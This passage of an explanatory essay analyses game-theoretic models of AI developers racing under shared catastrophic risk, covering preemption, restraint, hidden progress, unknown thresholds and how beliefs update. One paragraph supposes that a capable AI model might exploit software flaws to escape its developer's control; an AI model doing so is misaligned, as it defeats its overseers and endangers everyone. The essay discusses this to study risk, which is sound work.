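or 8.3% when the loss is 300. The rival's risk-taking has made the player bolder, raising its cutoff from 5% to 8.3%. When breakdowns were private and survivable, a rival had the opposite effect, and the player joined at full strength only below 62.5% instead of 75%. The player's caution is worth less here because the rival may destroy everything anyway. This calculation extends Keller and Rady's example and includes no first-mover advantage.

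If only the first system deployed were dangerous, a player that deployed after a rival would add no risk and would have no reason to hold back, whatever it believed about the danger.

### How a shared loss cancels

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, builds a model of the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) on this idea. AGI here means AI that can do all human cognitive work. Two players compete to deploy it, and the first deployment ends the game. Deploying costs I. With probability π the system is safe and worth V, of which the follower gets a share S. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each player D. The expected payoffs are

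Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines. Subtracting one from the other leaves (1 − 2S)πV − I, so leading is better than following whenever

V > I / [(1 − 2S)π]

The size of the catastrophe does not appear in this condition. Suppose that I = 10, π = 80%, V = 30 and the winner takes everything (S = 0). If D is 100, leading is worth −6 and following is worth −20. If D is 200, leading is worth −26 and following is worth −40. Leading is better by 14 in both cases.

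In this example the players race once V passes 12.5. A player with no rival would deploy only once the expected value was positive, which requires V above 37.5 if D is 100 and above 62.5 if D is 200. The range between the racing threshold and the no-rival threshold widens as the catastrophe gets worse. Tan calls this range the "suicide region" because players in it deploy at an expected loss.

Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive, so the follower's payoff is about zero and the harm from war does not cancel out when the state compares striking with refraining. The more destructive the war, the more a state must stand to gain before it strikes.

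Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that firms in a crowded market race even when AGI has a negative expected value, and they give a similar reason. Co-author Wioletta Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would affect firms whether or not they were in the market, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

### What the argument assumes about the rival

The follower's payoff assumes that the rival deploys. If neither player deployed, each would get 0, which is better than the −6 from leading. Tan treats the rival's acceleration as the default once a race is under way.

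That assumption can come true because the players suspect each other. Suppose both plan to wait until V reaches 37.5, where deployment breaks even, and each is equally likely to get there first. Each then has an expected payoff of −10, because there is an even chance that the rival deploys and leaves it with −20. A player who deploys slightly earlier loses almost nothing and removes that chance. The other then wants to deploy earlier still, and this continues until the value of V at which they plan to deploy has fallen to 12.5. This reasoning assumes that each player expects the other to deploy eventually, and that neither has time to respond once the other has deployed.

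The argument also assumes that the rival's deployment would be exactly as dangerous as one's own. But in Tan's model, systems become safer with more research time, and if waiting makes the eventual deployment safer, the size of the catastrophe matters again. Suppose that by holding back, a player lets the rival deploy somewhat later, with a 90% chance of safety instead of 80%. If D is 100, following is worth −10 and leading −6, so the player still prefers to lead. If D is 200, following is worth −20 and leading −26, so the player prefers to follow.

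If the player thinks its rival is more careless, a larger catastrophe makes it more eager to lead. If the chance of safety is 70% when the rival leads, leading is better by 24 when D is 100 and by 34 when D is 200. Tan calls the extra amount the saviour premium and cites Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Elon Musk as developers who have justified competing on these grounds. Two rivals can each believe the other is more careless, although at most one can be right.

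### Why a warning shot might change nothing

Tan argues that a limited AI disaster, often called a warning shot, would not persuade developers to slow down, though some people expect it to. If the disaster convinces the players that a catastrophe would do 200 units of harm rather than 100, both payoffs fall equally and the race continues. If each player thinks itself the safer one, the race speeds up.

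In Tan's view, a warning shot helps only if governments respond by changing the payoffs. In the example, a planner who counted both players' losses would deploy once V reached 62.5. The players' threshold would rise to that level if only the leader faced a liability of 200 for an unsafe deployment, or if the loser were guaranteed 40% of the prize. Tan acknowledges that nobody could post collateral worth twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but suggests that smaller liabilities would still help.

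The conclusion applies only to warnings about how bad a catastrophe would be. A warning shot might also show that safety methods work less well than developers thought. If the warning lowered π from 80% to 50%, the racing threshold would rise from 12.5 to 20, because an unsafe system wins no prize. That would stop a race over a prize of 15 but not one over a prize of 30.

### When restraint is stable

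In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation report, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reach a more hopeful result. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. The country that develops AGI first gets a payoff of A, and the other gets B. If only one accelerates, the other has a probability x, less than one half, of being first. If either accelerates, both face an expected loss of c.

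The table gives one country's payoffs for A = 100, B = 20 and x = 25%.

| | Rival restrains | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 60 | 40 − c |
| Accelerate | 80 − c | 60 − c |

If the rival accelerates, the cost appears in both payoffs and cancels, so accelerating is better by 20 whatever the danger. This is Tan's result. If the rival restrains, a country that accelerates creates a danger that would not otherwise exist. It gains 20 from its better chance of being first and loses c. Restraint is therefore stable when

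(0.5 − x)(A − B) < c

If c is below 20, each country accelerates regardless of what the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. This is the prisoner's dilemma of the title. If c is above 20, mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable, and each country does what it expects the other to do.

Tan replies that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins, when each side can still hope that the other will hold back. Both models imply the same response to a rival that is certain to accelerate, but they differ on whether AI developers must now expect their rivals to do so.

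Abraham and colleagues also study a version in which the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives. Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, each country can see what the other did, and both accelerate permanently if either accelerates once. If the countries' earnings before AGI arrives are the same at either pace, restraint is stable when c is above 2 instead of 20. A country that breaks the agreement benefits from its head start only if AGI arrives in that round, but it faces the danger of a race whenever AGI arrives.

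The threat works only if each side can detect acceleration, so Abraham and colleagues stress the need for verification. Their model also assumes that both countries agree on the danger, and that it is no greater when both accelerate than when one does. They leave out, among other things, the possibility that hasty development causes small accidents, leading to a public backlash that slows progress and reduces the first-mover advantage. Such accidents could slow the race even if the risk of a larger catastrophe cancelled out of each country's decision.

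### Racing or restraint at a known hazard

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh let the danger depend on how fast two firms develop. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1. A safety threshold, which stands for progress in safety research and institutions, advances at a speed g between 0 and 1. While the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms face a hazard of a terminal catastrophe. Developing at full speed raises a firm's own profits at a rate α and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate β.

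Suppose the firms start level with each other and with the safety threshold. If both keep to the threshold, their profits grow at g(α − β) a year and they face no hazard. With a discount rate of r, the value of this restraint, as a multiple of current yearly profit, is

1 / [r − g(α − β)]

If both race, their profits grow at α − β, but a catastrophe may end them. With a constant hazard rate λ, racing is worth

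1 / [r − (α − β) + λ]

Restraint is worth at least as much as racing if its denominator is no larger, that is, if r − g(α − β) ≤ r − (α − β) + λ. This simplifies to

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right side is the extra profit growth the firms get by racing together. If the hazard rises as the firms get further ahead of safety, λ in this condition is the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make racing worth as much as the rising hazard does.

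Joint restraint cannot last when the effective hazard is below this cutoff, because a firm that races gets at least the value of a joint race whatever its rival does, and that is more than it would get from joint restraint.

Suppose one firm is slightly ahead, level with the safety threshold, and its rival will race regardless. By slowing to speed g, the leader gives up (1 − g)α of profit growth a year and avoids the hazard until the rival catches up. If the hazard is above an upper cutoff, the leader does better by slowing down even though its rival never does. This cutoff is higher than the one for both firms slowing down, because a leader that slows alone doesn't benefit from slower progress by its rival.

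With α = 0.3, β = 0.2 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.05 and 0.15 a year.

| Effective hazard a year | What the firms can do in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | Race; lasting joint restraint is impossible |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | Race, or show restraint |
| Above 0.15 | Show restraint; racing regardless is no longer an equilibrium |

At a discount rate of 20%, restraint is worth 6.7 years of current profit, while racing at a hazard of 0.10 is worth 5 years. Both firms would therefore prefer restraint, but they may still race because neither can achieve restraint alone.

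Tan's cancellation occurs in this model too, but only in some situations. A firm that is ahead can reduce the hazard by slowing down, but a firm that is level with a racing rival cannot, because the rival's system determines the hazard. Development is also gradual, so each firm can respond when the other speeds up, whereas in Tan's model the first deployment ends the game. A warning shot that raised the estimated hazard from 0.04 to 0.16 could therefore lead racing firms to show restraint.

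Faster safety progress makes restraint easier. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.02 and 0.06, because firms give up less by keeping to the threshold. But firms that start far above the threshold keep racing, even under strategies that would produce restraint from a lower starting point, because safety would take too long to catch up.

### When each lab adds its own hazard

Li Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) studies a case in which only part of the hazard cancels. Three labs develop separate systems, and each contributes a third of the total hazard when all go at the same speed. A lab that slows down reduces its own contribution but remains exposed to the hazard from the other two.

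In Gan's example, racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% probability of catastrophe along the way. Under a common rule that maximises the labs' joint payoff, they take 69 months and the probability is 6%. Gan borrows the 75% figure from the AI Futures Project and presents it as a scenario rather than an estimate.

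The shared hazard explains only part of this difference. If speed no longer helps a lab win the commercial prize but the hazard remains shared, the labs take 55 months and the probability falls to 12%. If the labs still compete for the prize but each counts the full hazard of its own research, the probability falls only to 33%. Much of the danger comes from the combination of competition and shared hazard, since a lab that counts only a third of the hazard it creates will take more risk for any given prize.

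### Hidden progress and distrust

Restraint is harder to maintain when firms can hide what they are developing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* considers a case in which a firm's progress becomes visible, earns profits and creates risk only after a fixed delay. During that delay, a firm can race in secret and build a lead that its rival cannot undo.

With the numbers above, restraint can survive a delay of up to about four years if the hazard is 0.10 a year, but only about eight months if it is 0.06. As the hazard approaches the lower cutoff, restraint is worth less to the firms and can withstand less secrecy.

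Firms may also doubt that their rivals would ever stop. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable deal would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange. In its model, a firm that stops development can't restart, but it keeps the profits from what it has built. The hazard comes from developing more powerful systems and disappears once both firms have stopped.

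If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, competition may make little difference to how far they develop the technology. Each firm knows that once the hazard is high enough, if it stops, its rival will too. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, competing firms develop the technology at most about 15% further than a monopolist would.

Delays in noticing that a rival has stopped change this. With α = 0.3, β = 0.2 and a discount rate of 20% as before, and a hazard of 0.4 a year, a firm is worth 5 years of current profit if both stop together, 2 if both race until the catastrophe, and 1.25 if it stops but its rival never does. By Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, endless racing is an equilibrium if a firm takes more than five years on average to notice that its rival has stopped. If it notices sooner, and both firms are known to be rational, every equilibrium ends with both stopping.

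If each firm thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival would not stop under any circumstances, the firms can still agree to stop immediately when the average delay is three years. With a delay of two and a half years, they race until the catastrophe in every equilibrium. When news arrives faster, each firm loses less by continuing until it has proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops first. Endless racing stops being an equilibrium only when the delay falls below about 1.9 years, because a firm that stops first can then expect a rational rival to follow soon enough. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore do harm when firms have little trust in each other.

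### How a clean record could restart the race

All these models treat the hazard as known, so none shows how rivals respond to a disaster-free record. But in most of them, a lower hazard favours racing. This suggests that a disaster-free record could move rivals from restraint to racing if it lowers the hazard they perceive.

Using the numbers from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* again, suppose the firms do not know whether the hazard of racing is zero or 0.2 a year. Racing is worth 10 years of current profit if the technology is harmless and 3.3 if it is dangerous, while restraint is worth 6.7 either way. If the firms compare only permanent racing with permanent restraint, restraint is worth at least as much as racing when the probability of danger is 50% or more.

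At a 50% chance that the technology is harmful, the average hazard is 0.10 a year, but it affects the firms' choice only as much as a known hazard of 0.05. Uncertainty makes racing more attractive because the firms give extra weight to the possibility that the technology is harmless, in which case racing is very profitable.

Suppose the firms start at 60% and hold back. Just over two years of evidence from full risk-taking without a catastrophe would lower that figure to below 50%, and five years would lower it to 36%. Racing would then be worth 7.6, and restraint could no longer last. It might fail sooner if one firm were more optimistic than the other, because it lasts only while both firms hold back.

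Firms that keep to the safety threshold face no hazard in this model, so they learn nothing about the danger of racing from their own years without a catastrophe. They could learn only from risks that someone had taken, for example in an earlier race or by a third developer that never joined them in keeping to the threshold.

Abraham and colleagues' model leads to the same conclusion. If acceleration has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe with a loss of 100, the expected loss c is 30 and restraint is stable in the one-round game. If a record without catastrophes halves the estimated chance, c falls to 15 and both countries accelerate.

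Gan calculates that making safety research 25% more productive would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if labs kept to their original speed. But labs would respond to the lower danger by devoting more of their computing power to advancing capabilities, so the probability would fall only to 66%. Labs that had merely been lucky would have the same incentive to speed up, but no safety improvement to offset the extra risk.

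## When the danger lies beyond an unknown threshold

With a constant hazard rate, a dangerous technology eventually fails if players keep using it, even if they never use it more heavily. But a technology might be safe up to some level and disastrous beyond it. Players who stop before that level are permanently safe, but they don't know where it is.

*Threatening thresholds?* (Diekert, 2017) studies this problem in a game about a shared natural resource. Several users draw water from a reservoir that refills every year. If they take too much in any year, salt water gets in and ruins the reservoir permanently. They know their present use is safe, because it has done no harm, but they don't know how much more they could take.

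The users start from the same prior and learn from what happens. The collapse is a terminal catastrophe. The users are not in a race, since taking more gives a user more water but no lasting advantage over the others.

### What a safe step shows

Let L(x) be the prior probability that the threshold lies above x. If the players know that level s is safe, the chance that a further step of size d is safe too is

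L(s + d) / L(s)

Players who reach level s without disaster rule out every threshold below s, but the relative chances of the higher ones stay the same. Diekert calls this "affirmative" learning, because a safe step shows only that the new level is safe, not how near the threshold is. The working-paper version, *Threatening Thresholds?* (2015), compares the players to people walking towards a cliff in the dark.

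If the danger lies beyond an unknown threshold, rivals learn nothing more by staying at the same level. Only the highest level that anyone has tried matters, so ten years there without a catastrophe are no more informative than one. With a constant hazard rate, each additional year without a catastrophe is further evidence that the risk is low.

### Why players experiment at most once

In Diekert's worked example, the reservoir holds 100 units and the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100. A user's benefit each year is the square root of the number of units taken, and next year counts 80% as much as this year. Suppose a single user knows that 20 units a year are safe. Taking 20 forever is worth 22.4. The best plan is to go straight to 40, which is worth 25.3 on average despite a 25% chance of ruining the reservoir.

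Going to 30 first and then to 40 would not reduce the risk. The chance of surviving the first step is 70/80 and the chance of then surviving the second is 60/70, which multiply to 60/80, the same as going straight to 40. The user also gets less water in the first year, so the plan is worth only 25.1.

Splitting the step doesn't help, because the result of the first half can't change the user's decision about the second. If the first half crosses the threshold, there is nothing left to decide, and if it doesn't, the user learns only what it had already assumed when planning the second half. Diekert proves that one step is better than any longer series, and that several users can also reach their final level in one step in equilibrium. This remains true if the collapse follows only after a delay.

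Once the user has reached 40 safely, it stops for good. It has more to lose than it had at 20, and the threshold must now lie in a narrower range, so each extra unit is riskier. In Keller and Rady's game, by contrast, players become bolder after a period without accidents.

The table shows what happens when more users share the reservoir, again starting from a total of 20.

| Users | Total use after the step | Chance that the step ruins the reservoir | Total use at which they would take no step |
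|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 25% | 38 or more |
| 2 | 47 | 33% | 43 or more |
| 5 | 67 | 58% | 53 or more |
| 10 | 100 | 100% | 64 or more |

Each user gets all of its own extra water in the first year but bears only part of the loss if the reservoir collapses, so the users take too much risk. Each user also ignores the extra water that the others can use from then on if the step succeeds, which discourages risk-taking. This second effect causes the free-riding in Keller and Rady's game, but in this example the shared harm outweighs it.

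### When the threat keeps players cautious

If two users already know that 50 units are safe, neither needs an agreement or a punishment to hold back. Each receives 25 units a year, which is worth 25 in total. A user who took all the remaining water would get 75 units once and nothing afterwards, which is worth only 8.7. A small increase wouldn't benefit the user either. Diekert calls this shared restraint the cautious equilibrium, and for two users at 50 it is also the best joint outcome.

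Restraint depends on the present level being valuable enough. At a level of 20, two users take one excessive step and then stop, while ten empty the reservoir at once. Patience lowers the level required, so if next year counted 95% as much as this year, ten users would be content to stay at 43 instead of 64.

An aggressive equilibrium also always exists, in which everyone takes as much as possible because they expect the others to. If one of the two users at 50 is certain that the other will empty the reservoir, it does better by grabbing half of the water (worth 7.1) than by keeping to its usual share (worth 5). Tan's players race for the same reason, but here, by Diekert's method, each user should hold back unless it thinks there is more than an 89% chance that the other will grab everything.

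### When a clean record reassures

In the reservoir example, every safe step makes the next one riskier because of the prior, and other priors give different results. Suppose players can raise their activity one step at a time, and the first step has a 10% chance of crossing the threshold.

| Prior | Risk of the first step | Risk of the next step after four safe ones | After eight safe ones |
|---|---|---|---|
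| Threshold equally likely at any of ten steps | 10% | 16.7% | 50% |
| Exponential | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Heavy-tailed | 10% | 7.1% | 5.6% |

In the first row, four safe steps leave six places where the threshold could be, and eight leave only two. With an exponential prior, the threshold is never any closer than it was at the start. With a heavy-tailed prior, which gives a good deal of weight to very distant thresholds, each safe step suggests that the threshold is probably far away. (The numbers in the last row assume that the risk is 1 in 10 at first, 1 in 11 after one safe step, and so on.)

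A player who is sure that a limit exists somewhere within reach should have something like the first prior, while one who doesn't know how risky each step is should have something like the last. For the second player, a run of safe steps suggests a low risk per step, much as years without a catastrophe suggest a low hazard rate. Rivals who picture the danger differently could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same record.

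A safe record can make catastrophe less likely overall while making the next step riskier. Suppose there is a 50% chance that no threshold exists, and otherwise it is equally likely to be at any of ten steps. After eight safe steps, the chance that a threshold exists has fallen from 50% to 17%, but the risk of the next step has risen from 5% to 8.3%. A developer who says that experience has made catastrophe less likely and a critic who says that the next model is the most dangerous yet could both be right.

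Diekert assumes that the risk of an extra unit never falls as the safe level rises, which excludes heavy-tailed priors. With such a prior, success would still give players more to lose, but it would also make the next step safer, so players might not want to stop after succeeding.

### Threshold uncertainty in the laboratory

In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested how well people avoid a shared disaster when they are unsure of the threshold that triggers it. They put 500 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten chips costing €0.10 each and up to ten costing €1 each. Every contributed chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group contributed too few chips, each member lost €15.

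Some groups knew they needed exactly 150 chips. Others knew only a range in which every number was equally likely. The students first announced non-binding proposals and pledges, then contributed once.

Theory predicts that cooperation will fail if the range is wider than 15.8 chips. An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 return. If the range is 10 chips wide, one more chip within it raises the chance of safety by 10 percentage points, which is worth €1.50 to the buyer. If the range is 20 chips wide, the same chip is worth only €0.75, so each student would rather leave the purchase to someone else.

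| Chips needed | Average group contribution | Groups sure to avoid the disaster | Students who contributed at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 151 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 154 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 117 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 113 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 77 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The six other groups in the second row still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the disaster. In the bottom three rows, only one group had any chance, and it was 7%. So a small increase in uncertainty made cooperation collapse, close to where the theory predicted.

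Uncertainty about the size of the loss harms cooperation much less than uncertainty about where the threshold lies. In an earlier experiment, *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), groups cooperated to avoid a threshold even when they didn't know how bad it would be to cross it.

These results look worse for cooperation than Diekert's, in which players can hold back even when they know very little about the threshold. Diekert stresses that earlier models of threshold uncertainty were static, while his players can stay at a safe level year after year. It probably also matters that his players are safe if they carry on as before, while the students faced disaster unless they made sacrifices. A pause at a level of AI already known to be safe would be more like Diekert's case. The experiment would be the better guide if existing systems were already on course to cause a disaster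 and preventing it needed costly work from every developer.

### Do early warnings help?

If uncertainty is the obstacle, a warning that narrows it might restore cooperation. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) tested this in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, with 240 people in groups of six. Each player had $40 and could contribute up to $4 in each of ten rounds. If a group missed its threshold, its members lost 90% of what they had left.

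Ten groups knew that the threshold was $120. The other thirty knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. After five rounds, ten of the thirty unexpectedly learned that it lay between $84 and $156, and another ten that it lay between $108 and $132.

The wide warning achieved little. Groups that received it had a 38% chance of avoiding the disaster on average, compared with 42% for groups that received no warning. The narrow warning clearly raised contributions in the second half, and the average chance of avoiding the disaster was 61%. But with only ten groups of each kind, the improvement over no warning could be due to luck. A group with the narrow warning would have been completely safe if its members had contributed $22 each, but only two of the ten groups gave that much.

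A warning may also reveal that the danger is closer than people thought. *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points* reports a follow-up experiment by the same researchers, with 750 people in groups of five. The researchers first told some groups that they needed between 50 and 150 tokens. Halfway through, these groups learned that they would need about 150.

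They responded by contributing much more, but usually too late. Only 28% of groups reached 150 tokens after a moderately precise warning, and 36% after a very precise one. Among groups that knew from the start that they needed exactly 150, 64% succeeded. A group could contribute at most 100 tokens in the second half, so a group that had given 60 in the first half needed nearly the maximum from every member.

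Warning systems can also lead decision-makers to take more risk when no warning arrives. *Do early warning signals of tipping points lead to better decisions?* (Diekert, Heyen and colleagues, 2025) finds this effect in a model where an agency monitors a system and sends a signal when an indicator passes a trigger value.

In the ten-step example, the risk of the next step after four safe ones is 16.7%. Suppose a test detects 80% of thresholds lying just ahead and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the risk falls to about 4%, and a player who would otherwise have stopped may go on. But if the test actually detects only half of such thresholds, the risk is about 9%.

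### Does growing AI capability resemble a threshold?

Neither Diekert's model nor these experiments are about AI, so the comparison is an inference. The best argument for it is that new abilities create new ways to fail. An AI model that cannot find flaws in software cannot use them to escape its developer's control, however long it runs. The first model that can find them might use them to escape straight away. A long safe record with weaker models would then show little more than that their level of capability was safe. This fits Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's view that limited capabilities are the main reason today's risk is low, and Anthropic's concern about sudden changes as models are scaled up.

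The main argument against the threshold model is that smaller failures often come first, and developers can learn from them. A model may misbehave in a test or cause a minor security incident long before any model could cause a catastrophe. But small failures are a poor guide to dangers that depend on an ability no earlier model had.

This disagreement affects Robert Trager's case for frequent releases that each differ little from the last. In Diekert's basic model, small steps are no safer than one large step covering the same distance, because the total chance of crossing the threshold is the same. Small steps are safer if each one reveals something about what lies ahead, or if a small overshoot does less damage than a large one.

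Diekert examines the second possibility in a version where users can still share whatever water is left after a collapse, with less left the further they have gone. A single user then approaches its final level in several steps. Two rivals still get there in one step, unless they are extremely patient, because neither counts the extra damage that its overshoot does to the other.

AI developers often move in small steps because they cannot build a much more capable system all at once. Diekert shows that a limit on the size of each step leads players to experiment repeatedly even when they learn nothing about how near the threshold is. A series of modest releases is therefore not in itself evidence that developers are learning how close they are to danger.

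A quiet period is also weaker evidence of safety for AI than for the reservoir, because a model might be capable of causing a catastrophe and run for years before it does. Suppose that players in the ten-step example take four steps at once, and that crossing the threshold causes a disaster within a year only half the time. After a quiet year, there is still a 25% chance that they have crossed it. A more realistic model may be one in which the hazard begins at some level of capability, as in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, but nobody knows that level.

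The threshold can also move, because better safeguards may make a given level of capability safer and wider access may make it more dangerous. Developers may not know how capable a new model is until they have trained it, whereas water users can measure and choose how much they take.

The largest difference from AI development is that the reservoir has no prize for being first. A user that holds back keeps its equal share of the safe amount, and if a rival's step succeeds, it also gets an equal share of the extra water starting the following year. An AI developer that holds back may lose customers to a rival that doesn't.

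Adding a prize to the example makes the users take larger risks. Two users who start from 20 units take a step with a 33% chance of ruining the reservoir. If each could keep its own extra water permanently instead of sharing it after the first year, the same method gives a 50% chance. If each extra unit also permanently took a unit from the rival, the chance would be 75%. The level at which both are willing to stop would rise from 43 units to 56 in the first case and 71 in the second. The value of today's AI systems is a reason not to gamble with them, but it restrains a developer only if the developer expects to keep its share after stopping.

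## Whether a disaster-free record brings different beliefs together

Two developers who have seen the same catastrophe-free years may still disagree about the danger. In Bonatti and Hörner's model, players come to disagree because neither can see how much risk the other has taken. But rivals who see everything can also disagree if they start from different priors or have different ideas of how the danger works.

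### Different priors, same model

Suppose two rivals both accept the model behind the clean-record formula and differ only in their priors. Their learning is easiest to follow in odds, which are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 60% is the same as odds of 1.5 to 1. After a clean record,

posterior odds = prior odds × exp(−λKt)

Both rivals' log-odds fall by the same amount, λKt, so the gap between their log-odds stays constant. The gap between their probabilities eventually narrows, but it can widen first.

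The table shows this for an optimist who starts at 60% and a pessimist who starts at 99%. Time is measured in years of full use by one player, and λ is 0.2 a year.

| Years without a breakdown | How many times likelier the record is if the technology is safe | Optimist | Pessimist | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 60% | 99% | 39 |
| 11.5 | 10 | 13% | 91% | 78 |
| 25 | 150 | 1% | 40% | 39 |
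| 34.5 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 9% | 9 |

After 11.5 years the gap between the rivals' beliefs has doubled, although both have updated correctly on the same evidence. The gap is widest when their beliefs are equally far from 50%, at about 11% and 89%, and it doesn't return to its original size until 25 years after the start. If both had started below 50%, the gap would have narrowed from the beginning.

The constant gap in log-odds also means that the pessimist always reaches a given belief, including any cutoff the two share, 21 years of use after the optimist. With a hazard rate of 0.02 a year, the delay would be 210 years. The rivals will eventually agree, but probably long after any race between them is over.

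In the last row of the table, the two beliefs are only 9 percentage points apart, but the pessimist still thinks danger is 60 times as likely as the optimist does. The two would also still make opposite choices in the earlier example of a terminal catastrophe with a loss of 300, because their beliefs fall on opposite sides of the lone player's 5% cutoff.

Before the evidence arrives, each rival expects it to move the other's belief closer to its own. The pessimist thinks there is an 89% chance of a breakdown in the first 11.5 years, which would prove the danger to everyone. It therefore expects the optimist's estimate of the probability that the technology is dangerous to rise from 60% to about 90% on average. The optimist expects the pessimist's estimate to fall from 99% to about 96% on average. Both might therefore support further use of the technology to settle their disagreement.

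If a catastrophe would kill everyone, a disaster-free record can only move beliefs toward the optimist's view. Both the optimist and the pessimist become less worried the longer everyone survives, and if the catastrophe happens, no one will be left to learn that the pessimist was right.

### Same record, different models

Rivals may also disagree about what kind of danger they face. Suppose two developers raise the capability of their systems one step at a time. Rival A thinks it equally likely that every step carries a 20% risk of catastrophe or that no step carries any risk. Rival B is sure that catastrophe will occur at some threshold, which is equally likely to lie at any of ten steps. Both put the risk of the first step at 10%.

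The table shows their estimates for the next step and those of an outsider who at first thinks the two models are equally likely to be right.

| Safe steps so far | Rival A | Rival B | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 5.8% | 16.7% | 10.8% |
| 8 | 2.9% | 50% | 14.9% |

Each safe step reassures A and makes B more worried about the next one. The rivals at first agreed on the risk of the next step, but after eight safe steps they are 47 points apart.

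The record of eight safe steps favors A, who gave it a 58% chance, over B, who gave it only 20%. The outsider therefore ends up 74% confident in A's model. But its estimate of the next step's risk still rises, because B's model now implies such a high risk that even a 26% chance of its being right outweighs A's lower estimate.

### When opinions merge

In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the main theorem about whether shared evidence produces agreement. If two people with different priors watch the same sequence of events forever, their opinions about the future will converge, provided they agree on which events are possible. Miller and Sanchirico (1996) explain this result in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*.

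The distance between the two people's opinions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same future event. If the first person considers nothing possible that the second has ruled out, a condition called absolute continuity, the first can be certain that this distance will shrink to zero. If neither has ruled out anything the other considers possible, both can be certain of it.

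The proof, which QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* sets out in full, tracks the ratio between the probabilities that the two people gave to the events so far. Under the condition, this ratio eventually settles at a fixed positive number. If the two still disagreed about the future, further events would keep changing the ratio, so once it has settled, they must be making almost the same predictions.

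People can nearly agree about the next event long before they fully agree. In QuantEcon's example, a sceptic and an optimist watch a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. The sceptic starts by giving heads an 11% chance, and the optimist 89%. After 600 flips, their probabilities for heads on the next flip differ by about one percentage point, but their probabilities for some claims about the long-run share of heads still differ by 23 points.

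The rivals who started at 60% and 99% meet the condition, because neither ruled out danger or safety. Rivals A and B do not, because A thinks there is a 55% chance of ten safe steps, which B considers impossible. A has ruled out nothing that B considers possible, so B can be certain that they will eventually agree, but only because B is certain of a catastrophe within ten steps.

If B gave A's model even a 10% chance of being right, their risk estimates would move further apart at first, then meet after ten safe steps. After nine safe steps, B's estimate of the next step's risk would have risen from 10% to 62%, while A's would have fallen to 2.4%. If the tenth step was also safe, both would put the risk of an eleventh at 1.9%. So a developer who grows more alarmed with every success isn't necessarily closed to evidence, though it may take a very dangerous step to change its mind.

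The theorem sets no limit on how long agreement takes, and it covers only predictions about what people will observe. If two rivals put the danger at 80% and 95%, and both stay with the safe technology, they agree that they will see no breakdowns. But they can disagree forever about what would happen if they used the risky technology.

### Agreeing on the evidence but not on the danger

Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) show in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* that even unlimited evidence may leave people divided if they are slightly unsure what it means. In their model, two people watch a public series of signals to learn about something they cannot observe directly. They eventually agree on how often each signal occurs, but may still disagree about how to interpret that frequency.

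Their main example could be adapted to AI by supposing that an optimist puts the chance that AI is dangerous at 33% and a pessimist puts it at 67%. Both watch a long series of safety tests. The optimist expects dangerous systems to fail 70% of the tests and harmless ones to fail 30%, while the pessimist expects 75% and 25%. Each thinks these rates could be off by up to one percentage point either way, and also allows for a 1% chance that the tests reveal nothing, in which case any failure rate is equally likely.

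The table shows what each believes after an unlimited number of tests.

| Long-run failure rate | Optimist's probability of danger | Pessimist's probability of danger |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 33% | Almost 100% |
| 70% | Almost 100% | 67% |
| 50% | 33% | 67% |
| 30% | Almost 0% | 67% |
| 25% | 33% | Almost 0% |

If the failure rate settles at 70%, the optimist sees what it expected from a dangerous system. The pessimist expected 75% or 25%, so it concludes that the tests are uninformative and returns to its prior. The optimist is now more worried than the pessimist. In every row, their beliefs differ by at least 33 points, even though they agree on the failure rate and on what future tests will show.

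At the start, each rival is 99% sure that it will learn the truth and that the other won't. Acemoglu and colleagues show that this persists as the 1% doubt shrinks towards zero, as long as the margin of error stays smaller than the difference between the rates the two rivals expect.

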